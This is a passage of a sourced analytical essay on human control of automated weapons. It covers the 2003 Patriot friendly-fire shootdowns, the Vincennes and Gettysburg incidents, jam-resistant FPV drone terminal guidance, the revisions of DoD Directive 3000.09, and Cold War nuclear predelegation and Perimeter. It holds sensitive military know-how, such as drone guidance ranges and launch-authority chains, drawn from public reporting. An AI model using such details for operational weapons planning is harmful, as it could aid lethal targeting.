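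The British summary does not name the engagement mode. It describes a crew that had to decide whether to engage and then launched the missile, which fits semi-automatic mode better than automatic. Other accounts suggest automatic mode. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating protocol in the war was "largely automatic". Bertuccelli wrote in 2004 that the shootdowns were "believed" to have happened in automatic mode. Hawley blames both on the Army's reliance on that mode. He adds that after the Tornado's loss, commanders looked for a way to let batteries "remain" in automatic mode, so many were presumably already using it. Paul Scharre's preface to Hawley's report attributes both incidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures, which doesn't settle which mode was in use.

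None of these accounts describes what the battery crew that shot down the Tornado did at their consoles. The British board had witness statements and worked alongside the American investigators, so its description of the launch is the better evidence. The shootdown is therefore best treated as a case in which people chose to fire because they believed the machine's classification. If the battery was in automatic mode after all, the crew had a minute to veto the launch and did not do so.

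### The F/A-18

Commanders responded to the Tornado's loss by having batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready, which gave them what Hawley calls a "second look". In effect, this restored human approval at a different step. The table shows how the mode and launcher settings worked together.

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
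|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch at any track that meets the criteria, unless an operator halts it |

Nothing fires while the launchers are on standby, so semi-automatic and automatic modes look alike. Making the launchers ready is harmless in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires a missile if a threat is already on the screen.

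On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk when Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley writes that the director either did not know about the setting or forgot it under pressure.

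The interceptor then homed in on the wrong target. The PAC-3, the newer of Patriot's two interceptors, turns on its own seeker as it approaches a target, which it destroys by hitting it. The seeker detected no ballistic missile where the track had been, but it did detect White's aircraft, and the collision killed him. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew they had engaged an F/A-18.

In this case, an automatic setting was left on while another order made the launchers ready, but the evidence for the order is stronger than the evidence for the setting. Central Command's investigation, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, confirms that two batteries reported a missile and that the command centre ordered the targeted battery "to launch status". The claim that the automatic setting was on comes from Hawley, whom the Army asked to study the incidents, and the Defense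 Science Board's finding on the operating protocol is consistent with it.

The two accounts differ on what the director intended. Central Command's investigators wrote that the command centre's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that they meant to fire. If so, a person approved an attack on a missile that did not exist, and the automatic setting only saved him a step. In Hawley's account, the order to fire was unintended, so the director did not know that he was authorising a launch. A confirmation step before launch would have helped if the order was unintended, but if the staff meant to fire, it would have helped only by giving them time to discover that the track was false.

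The investigators also disagreed about blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not ending the engagement after the launch, when the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) quotes a Central Command spokeswoman as saying that no disciplinary action was warranted.

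Patriot classified both aircraft as missiles and shot them down. The Defense Science Board notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. It was there to stop ballistic missiles, and could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. A rule that operators must approve every shot at an aircraft would not have protected either aircrew, because the system had not classified either target as an aircraft. Any approval requirement that applies only to certain kinds of target depends on the machine's classification in this way, as does an Aegis doctrine statement.

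### The F-16 that attacked a Patriot radar

In the third incident of the war, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. Bertuccelli dates it to 25 March and says a Patriot radar had "illuminated" the fighter, meaning that the radar's beam was on it. The F-16's missile destroyed the radar but injured no one. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter. The Defense Science Board adds that the attackers believed the battery was an enemy missile system.

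The public accounts do not give the battery's engagement mode, but it hardly matters because the pilot decided to shoot and Patriot did not fire. The incident is still relevant to how crews choose a mode, since radar tracking is a threat to a pilot, who may respond with force. An air-defence system can therefore provoke an attack by a friendly aircraft before anyone has approved a launch.

### Two aircraft in 41,000 flights

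The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight of the engagements as definite successes and the ninth as a probable one. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory found that two of Patriot's eleven engagements in the same war, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, so those two aircraft were about one flight in 20,000. The invented automation in the previous section wrongly engaged 2% of harmless tracks and the invented human 0.5%, which here would have meant about 820 and 205 aircraft. Patriot's rate was far lower than either, but nearly a fifth of its engagements were still against friendly aircraft because there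 were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

There were more chances for a mistake than the number of sorties suggests. About 60 Patriot units were in the field, and the board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At that scale, even an extremely rare classification error will occur.

The board thought that the design suited heavy missile attacks and poorly matched this war, in which no such attack came and enemy missiles arrived at an average rate of one every three days. It did not think automatic operation was wrong in itself. There were good reasons to have the mode available, since nobody knew the rate beforehand, several missiles might have come at once, and the coalition feared chemical warheads. But those reasons do not justify keeping it on between attacks, with friendly aircraft overhead and no missile in the air.

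The numbers aren't enough to work out how many of the nine missiles Patriot would have stopped under human approval. Hawley, a critic of the automatic mode, accepts that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and fast for a person to control each step. The strongest criticism is therefore of how the Army used the mode and prepared its crews for it.

### Why the crews trusted the machine

The British board found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crews had learned to recognise threats in general, but had little practice in spotting the particular threats from Iraq or in recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board also found that training had taught operators to trust the software, and Bertuccelli noted that the simulators did not prepare them for false targets. Crews trained this way had seldom, if ever, seen the system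 make a mistake before combat.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing according to which some of the skills Patriot officers needed to keep track of what was in the air had "atrophied" during twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. The Army had thus prepared its officers mainly for the task in which the system left them least to do, and they had less practice at tracking aircraft, where their own knowledge could have corrected the system's mistakes.

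Hawley traces this to the first Gulf War, from which the Army concluded that the automation was reliable. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley thinks this was a mistake, because operators of a more automated system have fewer routine tasks but need to understand the system more deeply to recognise the rare cases in which it is wrong. Before 2003, training emphasised rote drills that qualified crews quickly. Hawley argues that operators trained this way become brittle, as the software is, and handle expected situations but fail in unexpected ones.

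He concludes that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. If the crew will approve whatever the computer recommends, as may have happened with the Tornado, switching from automatic to semi-automatic adds a delay and a button press but very little judgement.

Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army against the automatic mode in a 1992 paper and events in 2003 proved him right. But the Defense Science Board and the British board reached the same view of the training from separate investigations. One of the Army's lead technical investigators also told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley writes that specialists can foresee what kinds of error will occur, but not when they will happen or how many there will be.

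### What the Army and the Air Force changed

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. This restored strict human approval and gave the decision to people outside the battery who had a better view of friendly aircraft. Hawley judged that the new procedure was often too slow for ballistic missiles and that it effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot would have had to stop, so nobody found out how much protection the coalition had given up. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

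The commanding general of the Army's air-defence centre, Michael Vane, then asked for a study of how the crews had performed. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and wanted to know how to make people vigilant at the right moment. Hawley believes that people are very poor at watching a machine for long periods and stepping in when it fails, and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do so reliably.

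The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley regards as its most important change. It added more oversight of engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into the training, and taught operators how to question the computer's classification instead of accepting it. But it did not make the courses much longer, and its personnel system continued to move people out of the control station before they were truly proficient. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when the test departed from its script and operators faced something unfamiliar.

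The Defense Science Board had also asked for software and displays that gave operators more oversight and control of major actions, and for repairs to the encrypted IFF system. Many exercises had already shown that this system performed poorly, and the board was puzzled that nobody had committed the resources to fix it. Better identification has an advantage over both human approval and automatic engagement because it reduces wrongful shots without slowing the crew down.

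Hawley would still use automatic engagement against a saturation attack by ballistic missiles. He also warns that crews can trust the system too little and hold it back when there is no time for delay. His proposals would take longer and cost more than changing a setting. Crews would have to learn when to trust the system through long practice with difficult cases, and developers would have to test it with real operators early enough to change the design.

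### When people made the decision

Human approval has also failed, and one such failure killed far more people than both Patriot shootdowns. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its captain authorised the launch believing that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards him. The aircraft was an Airbus on a scheduled flight. It was climbing, and the ship's own system had recorded the climb correctly.

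In the Tornado's case, the system gave the crew wrong information, and they believed it. On the Vincennes, the system had the right altitude, but the crew misread or misreported it while under attack and expecting an enemy. The approval step worked in the formal sense, because no missile was launched until the captain had approved it. This doesn't mean that automatic mode would have spared the airliner. That would have depended on the doctrine statements in force, and on whether whoever wrote them had anticipated an airliner flying towards a warship during a battle.

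A more recent case is better documented. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea as they returned to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile hit the first jet, whose crew ejected and survived. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile of the kind Yemen's Houthi rebels had been firing at the carrier group. The Navy's investigators found that the captain had decided to shoot and that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him.

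Much of that information had not reached him. The ship's IFF system had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on duty did not know it was not working. The data link that shares positions among ships and aircraft had been unreliable for weeks. The cruiser had restricted its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead also had a fault. The crew had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning the strike that led to the Houthi attack. U.S. Fleet Forces Command lists "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes, meaning the captain's subordinates did not challenge him firmly enough.

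The battle watch captain, who had the authority to halt the engagement, had time to intervene. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Even with a stop button and several minutes to use it, an operator may not intervene if they cannot tell what is happening.

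The published findings do not give the Aegis settings in force that night, so the case is evidence about human decisions, not automatic engagement. It shows how much a human decision can depend on the machine, since the captain's approval could not make up for an IFF fault that kept him from identifying his own aircraft. The Navy found that the fault lay partly in software that other ships also used, and it has since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis.

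Even less is known about the latest case. *Three US fighter jets accidentally shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses* (Britzky, Regan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, during the war with Iran, and that all six crew members survived. Cumhuriyet's *Kuveyt'te üç F-15 savaş uçağı nasıl düşürüldü?* describes conflicting claims about the weapon, with anonymous sources pointing to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 and other experts to a Patriot. Until investigators establish which weapon fired and in which mode, the incident can't be counted on either side of the comparison.

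### Whether human control still means anything

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and examines failures involving four of them, including Patriot and the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes. Bode and Watts argue that as designers gave more tasks to machines, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, with a small but impossibly complex role. In their view, this made human control "meaningless" in two ways. In a particular engagement, operators often cannot deliberate, because the system is too fast and its work too complicated. Over the decades, each step of automation also lowered the amount of control that militaries regard as acceptable, without anybody openly deciding to lower it.

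Patriot's history fits the second claim well. In 1984 the guidance was to avoid automatic mode, and by 2003 crews used it routinely. In between, the Army fought one war in which the mode appeared to work. The Air Force's restrictions after the F/A-18's loss are evidence against a steady decline, since they gave people back some control and Hawley found them still in place 14 years later.

Bode and Watts write that to exercise meaningful control, an operator must understand how the system reaches its decisions and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice of target. They would also let the operator abort an attack. On Hawley's account, the tactical director in the F/A-18 case lacked the required understanding of the system, because he did not have in mind what his order would make the launchers do. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked much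 of the required understanding of the situation, and their training had discouraged them from questioning the machine's choice of target. The captain of the Gettysburg had full authority over his weapons but understood too little of what was around him.

One objection to their argument is that they studied only failures. Four systems that shot down the wrong aircraft can show how human control breaks down, but not how often, because nobody investigates the cases in which an operator doubted a symbol on the display and held fire. Missing data also prevents a fair comparison between human approval and automatic engagement. The deadliest mistake described here followed human approval, and the clearest failure of an automatic setting killed one man, but judging which mode is safer would require knowing how many hours crews spent in each and how many friendly aircraft flew past them. No public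 record gives those figures.

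## Drones that continue an attack after losing contact with the operator

An enemy soldier can cut an attack drone off from its operator by turning on a jammer, whereas in the air-defence cases someone on the defenders' own side chose the mode.

The usual attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft carrying explosives that a pilot steers using video from its camera. When a jammer drowns the radio link in noise, the pilot can no longer steer and the attack ends. Most unmanned systems then fall out of the sky or drift off course, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

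When jamming cuts the link to a drone with onboard guidance, the drone steers itself to the target, and the pilot, who could otherwise have turned it away until the last second, can no longer intervene. The enemy determines when this switch happens, but the designers decide beforehand what the drone will do. Because no signal gets through, the software cannot tell whether the pilot is content with the attack or trying to call it off, so the designers have to choose a single response for both cases, either stopping or continuing.

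The link can also fail without jamming. FPV drones descend as they attack, and hills, trees or the curve of the Earth can then block the signal. The radar horizon formula also applies to radio links. If the pilot's antenna stands 5 m above flat ground, a drone 20 km away loses line of sight to it below about 7 m.

### From marking the target to the explosion

Several people usually take part before the software takes over. CSIS counts three to six for one FPV strike, including the pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosives and a commander who decides whether to engage. The pilot flies towards the target, finds it on the video and marks it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 survey of Russian and Ukrainian efforts, found that drones with such software still needed an operator to identify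 the target and generally needed some communication with the operator.

After that, the software tracks the marked object across video frames and steers the drone towards it. Engineers call this *terminal guidance*. The distance at which it can begin has grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, guides the drone over the last 400 to 500 m, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde.

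While the link works, the pilot can watch the approach and override it, so the drone is under supervised autonomy. If the link fails, the drone operates unsupervised until it hits or misses. At an assumed speed of 25 m/s, this lasts at most 20 seconds if the link fails 500 m from the target, and 80 seconds if it fails at 2 km. The pilot has already approved the target, so jamming the link removes only the ability to override the attack. Other designs can go on to attack targets nobody approved.

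### What the person decided

| Design | What the person decided | What the software determines | Calling off the attack without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the attack on a locked target | To attack this particular vehicle or person | The course | Impossible unless the link returns |
| Chooses again among similar targets if it loses the first | To attack one target and, in effect, others that resemble it | The course and possibly the target | Impossible unless the link returns |
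| Searches an area without a chosen target | To send the drone there with a description of what to attack | The target, the course and the time | Impossible unless the link returns, perhaps for much longer |

In all three designs, the operator can call off the attack while the link works, if the drone has an abort command and the operator notices the mistake in time. After the link fails, only a rule in the software can stop the drone, such as one that makes it break off when it loses sight of the target.

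Completing an attack and choosing a new target are harder to separate in practice than in the table. Suppose a pilot marks the second tank in a column, and smoke hides it for two seconds. When the smoke clears, the software has to find the tank again. If it searches only where the tank should be, it will probably return to the same one. If it takes the best match anywhere in the picture, it may lock on to the third tank, even though no one designed the drone to choose targets. CSIS's 2025 study lists fast-moving and camouflaged targets as hard for the software to track, so such losses are probably not rare. Some manufacturers deliberately offer the ability to search for targets. The German company Helsing advertises that its HX-2 drone can search for, re-identify and engage targets without a continuous data connection, which could mean either returning to the same vehicle or picking another.

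The Russian V2U is the best candidate for a drone that searches by itself, but *Defining Autonomy* is inconsistent about it. In one passage, it says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that the V2U has only "come closest". Later, it says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements could be true if the second uses "fully autonomous" more loosely, but the paper doesn't make clear how often a V2U has selected a target that no person had seen.

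### How often the drones hit, and how many there are

Three sets of figures allow some comparison.

| Source of the figures | Without onboard guidance | With onboard guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, July 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% (a forecast) |
| CSIS interviews, March 2025 | About 10–20% | About 70–80% |
| Early trials of TFL-1, 2025 | No figure | 10 hits in 10 launches |

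The official gave his figures to Reuters, and The Christian Science Monitor repeated them. He said jamming was the main reason for the misses. The CSIS study is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, several of whom had products to sell or budgets to defend. Nobody ran a controlled test in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software.

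CSIS concludes that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. That is about right for a unit whose hit rate starts at 20%. A unit that already hits with 30–50% of its drones would improve only 1.6 to 2.7 times by reaching 80%. CSIS also attributes the gain partly to drones needing less pilot skill, so much of it may come from less skilled pilots hitting more often while the link still works. None of the figures covers only attacks in which the link failed.

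The study's figures are internally consistent. A crew needs about eight drones on average to hit once at a 12% hit rate, and between one and two at 75%. This matches the study's report that units now use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. But a hit in these figures can mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

The TFL-1 result is less impressive than it sounds. A module with a true hit rate of only 74% would have a 5% chance of hitting ten times out of ten, so the trials are compatible with the CSIS range. They also took place before Russian units had much chance to adapt to the module.

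A hit rate also doesn't show how often the automation attacks the wrong thing, which is the most important error for this question and a necessary input to the expected-loss rule. These figures count both a drone that crashed in a field and one that struck a passing car as misses.

Drones that complete an attack on a locked target have spread quickly from a small base. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* reports that in September 2025 the developer announced the Vyriy-10, already a common FPV drone, would come with the TFL-1 module as standard. *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*, from UAS Vision, reports that roughly 20 brigades have the module. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates large-scale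 use on FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. MeriTalk reports that by September 2026 General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, was citing as a lesson for US forces drones that continue by computer vision after losing their links. There are no comparable figures for drones that choose another target or search an area.

Many crews avoid losing contact by using fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable that can be many kilometres long and is unaffected by radio jamming. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) puts their share at 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian drones, but gives no source for the figures. If they are roughly right, pilots can still turn away a large part of both fleets despite jamming. However, the cable adds weight and can snag or break.

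### The American rule on lost communications

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not previously selected. A drone that lost contact could therefore complete an attack on a target the operator had already selected, but could not choose a new one. Three senior officials could approve weapons that fell outside this rule. An administrative revision in 2017 did not change the rule.

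The Department of Defense removed the sentence when it reissued the directive in January 2023. Neither the policy section nor the definitions contain it, so anyone who cites it as current American policy is citing a cancelled version.

The deletion has less practical effect than it seems to. A drone designed to pick new targets after losing its link does not count as semi-autonomous, because it has an autonomous mode. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the new text makes clear that a weapon with such a mode needs review. The exemptions for defensive weapons would not cover a drone sent out to attack tanks.

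A drone can still be allowed to choose another target without that review if the operator selected a whole group, such as one particular formation of tanks. The drone may then move from the second tank in the formation to the third, but not to a similar tank in the next village.

Removing the 2012 sentence weakened the rules on accidental engagements. That sentence told designers what the weapon must not do if it lost contact with its operator. The current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the designers intended, so a drone whose tracker jumps to the wrong vehicle still counts as a semi-autonomous weapon that has failed. The directive does list jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure, and it requires designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but this is a looser standard than forbidding them.

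The directive's limits on time and area partly fill the gap. A drone that exceeds them without a link has to stop, because it cannot get further input from the operator. But the limits do not require a drone to stop just because it has lost the link.

The wording may change soon. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update by 3 September, but no new text was public by early October. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about any revision that would limit operators' ability to exercise human judgement. The US rules do not bind the two armies that use these drones most. Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, according to CSIS's 2025 study.

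### Whether an earlier decision still counts

A delay between the decision to attack and the impact doesn't by itself turn a human decision into a machine's. The target area can also change after an artillery crew fires. A shell may fly for half a minute and the crew can't recall it, but nobody doubts that the crew decided to fire.

A gunner knows the flight time and knows they can't check the target again after firing, so they can refuse a shot near a busy road. A drone pilot may mark a target early because they expect to keep watching it. If the link then fails, the drone attacks on an approval that the pilot meant as provisional. Whether the marking was a full decision depends on whether the pilot would still have marked the target knowing that the approval was final.

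The pilot also loses the most useful part of the video, because a vehicle looks four times as wide from 250 m as it does from 1 km. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot who goes by Mex recalls a 20 km strike on "what appeared to be a Russian tank", which he says his unit could not have hit without the guidance. A pilot who marks such a target from far away and then loses the picture never gets the closer view that might have corrected the identification. The Tornado's case was similar, since the British board thought a few more observations would probably have changed the classification.

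The longer a drone flies after losing contact, the more the scene around its target can change. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 30 m in 20 seconds and 120 m in 80 seconds, enough to reach the marked vehicle from a neighbouring house. In five minutes that person could walk 450 m, and the people around the target may all be different. Tracking software compensates for the target's movement but not for people arriving nearby. Software working as designed could also keep following a soldier who had dropped his rifle and raised his hands.

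The directive's test for homing missiles that lock on after launch is also useful here. Those missiles count as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that maximises the probability that the seeker, when it turns on, will find only the selected targets within its view. For drones, the test depends on what else could plausibly have come into view, or close to the target, since the pilot last saw it. A 20-second lock on a lone vehicle in an open field passes easily, but a five-minute-old marking in a village street does not, even if the drone hits exactly the vehicle that the pilot marked. If the drone searches for a target, the person has judged only an area and a description, which is much closer to writing an Aegis doctrine statement than to choosing a target.

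Designers could build the test into the drone by letting the approval expire. The drone would break off its attack if it lost its link for, say, 20 seconds, or if the target left an area the pilot had drawn. It would then abandon some attacks that would have hit genuine targets, and an enemy who learned the time limit would place jammers farther forward so that the time ran out before the drone arrived.

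## Delegating nuclear launch authority in advance

The designers of an attack drone have to decide beforehand what it will do if it loses contact with its operator. Governments with nuclear weapons face the same question about losing contact with their leaders. An attack could kill a president or cut his communications before he had decided whether to retaliate, and an enemy who expected this might be tempted to strike first. Hoffman writes in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* that Soviet leaders from Leonid Brezhnev onwards feared American missiles could kill them within minutes. A Pentagon advisory panel concluded in 1978 that a president caught in Washington would have to choose between commanding his forces until the attack killed him and trying to escape.

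Both countries responded by making part of the decision in advance. The United States gave generals and admirals conditional authority to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders to its missiles after the leadership was dead.

### What American commanders could do

In 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory, and in late 1959 he approved broader instructions for senior commanders, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). These commanders included the heads of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic and of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers and missiles. If nobody could reach the president or his successors after a nuclear attack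 on the United States, the Secretary of Defense could also order retaliation (National Security Archive, 2001).

How much a commander could do alone depended on the kind of attack. The table is based on a 1964 summary that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote for President Lyndon Johnson, and on the National Security Archive's commentary on it.

| Situation | What the commander could do | Duty to consult the president |
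|---|---|---|
| Bombers approach, or submarines are about to launch missiles at the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas | None |
| Soviet forces attack US forces abroad | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory unless the United States is also under attack | Make every effort that does not endanger the command |
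| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States | Order an attack on Soviet territory (Strategic Air Command) | Make every effort that does not endanger the command |

Eisenhower was most willing to delegate nuclear launch authority in advance where he thought it could do the least harm. He considered advance permission to hit military targets far from civilians "a very much less serious matter" than permission to bomb the Soviet Union.

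He also spent more than two years tightening the wording. A commander had to know that an attack had actually happened. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs required the commander of Strategic Air Command to authenticate the attack by procedures the president had approved. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, from The President and the Bomb, describes a 1957 draft that limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report to the president at once. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could communicate with the president or a successor. Commanders could not delegate it to subordinates without the president's specific approval.

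These limits were weaker in practice. Communications between Washington and the Pacific Command in Hawaii failed for part of each day, so its commander, Admiral Harry Felt, routinely met the condition of being out of contact. He reportedly passed the authority on to the next level of command, which had similar interruptions in its contact with Hawaii. Because these outages happened daily, they were poor evidence of a nuclear attack, and the requirement to verify the attack was almost the only effective safeguard.

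The instructions also covered conventional attacks. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, points out that if Soviet-led forces had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear ones. Eisenhower had reservations about this but accepted it because he believed the Soviet leaders would not choose to destroy themselves.

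### Orders that outlived their reasons

In January 1961, Bundy warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that a subordinate commander who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in place, and they were still in force during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, said in January 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide on a response. But in March 1964 McNamara recommended that Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions.

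Until October 1968, the orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. This applied whichever country had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) contains the record of the meeting at which Johnson's advisers unanimously asked him to change this. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, told him, "This was dangerous." Johnson agreed to the change the next day. The new orders allowed commanders to launch a limited response against the country responsible and required them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

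By then, the main war plan had for several years let the president withhold attacks on particular countries, so he could spare China. The orders to be followed if the president was dead apparently had no such option. Even carefully chosen emergency instructions, like Eisenhower's, have to be revised when the situation changes, and extreme secrecy leaves few people who could notice that they are out of date.

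It is not publicly known whether American pre-delegation still exists. Bruce Blair, a former analyst at the Brookings Institution, traced it into the 1980s. Unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times in 1998 that some elements remained, according to its article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. Later plans for preserving the line of presidential succession may have replaced it.

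### How Perimeter works

In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes how the leadership would give them that ability, drawing partly on a book by Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel. When the early-warning system raised an alarm, the duty officer at the General Staff, the military's central command, would set up a conference call, which probably had to include the head of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would use their "nuclear suitcases", portable terminals, to send a *preliminary command*.

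The preliminary command made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not order a launch, so leaders could send the command on weaker evidence than a launch order would require. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the leaders were still alive, they could order retaliation or decide against it.

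The same command also gave at least one reserve command post conditional authority to launch. Before using it, the post had to establish that nuclear explosions had occurred and that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. It could then launch Perimeter's command missiles, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. In flight, these would broadcast the launch order to missiles in their silos, bypassing the officers in between.

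The Soviet Union tested this chain on 13 November 1984. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the General Staff sent a coded message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station ordered the launch of a communications rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site, and the rocket relayed the order to an intercontinental missile, which flew to a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence detected two launches 40 minutes apart and at first took them for an ordinary test.

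### Whether it could launch without people

Blair called Perimeter a doomsday machine. In his account, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest was automatic. The equipment registered the explosions and the loss of contact, composed the launch order and transmitted it. If he is right, the launch did not require human approval, because the people in the bunker did not have to judge whether to retaliate.

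Others describe the team as a real safeguard. According to an account quoted in Daily Kos (2009), Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic version, the "Dead Hand", but thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers, so they put men in a bunker as a "human firewall". Podvig (2006), in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, also denies that Perimeter ever had an automatic response. His best evidence is a 1985 document in which Oleg Belyakov, a senior Communist Party official responsible for the arms industry, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had not received enough attention. Belyakov would hardly have written this a few months after the 1984 test if the test had demonstrated such a system.

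The two sides are partly describing different steps. Podvig accepts that missiles could leave their silos without any action by the local crews, and the 1984 test is good evidence that the launch was automated in this sense. But the test began with a message from the General Staff, and its success does not show whether a crew in a real war would have had a choice. The United States had very similar communications rockets without an automatic trigger, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*.

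Podvig writes that Soviet documents show the system never operated in automatic mode, but that outsiders don't know how much freedom the crew at the reserve post had. The evidence favours the view that the crew had to decide, though they may have been a weak check. Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, they would have had little to compare the machine's signals with, and their orders would have specified what to conclude.

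### Why delegation might prevent a hasty launch

A leader who is warned of an attack and believes that waiting would make retaliation impossible has a reason to launch before anyone can confirm the warning. If someone else can retaliate after his death, he can wait for the first explosions and avoid starting a war over a false alarm. Yarynich defended Perimeter in similar terms. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he said in a 2009 interview reproduced in the History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*.

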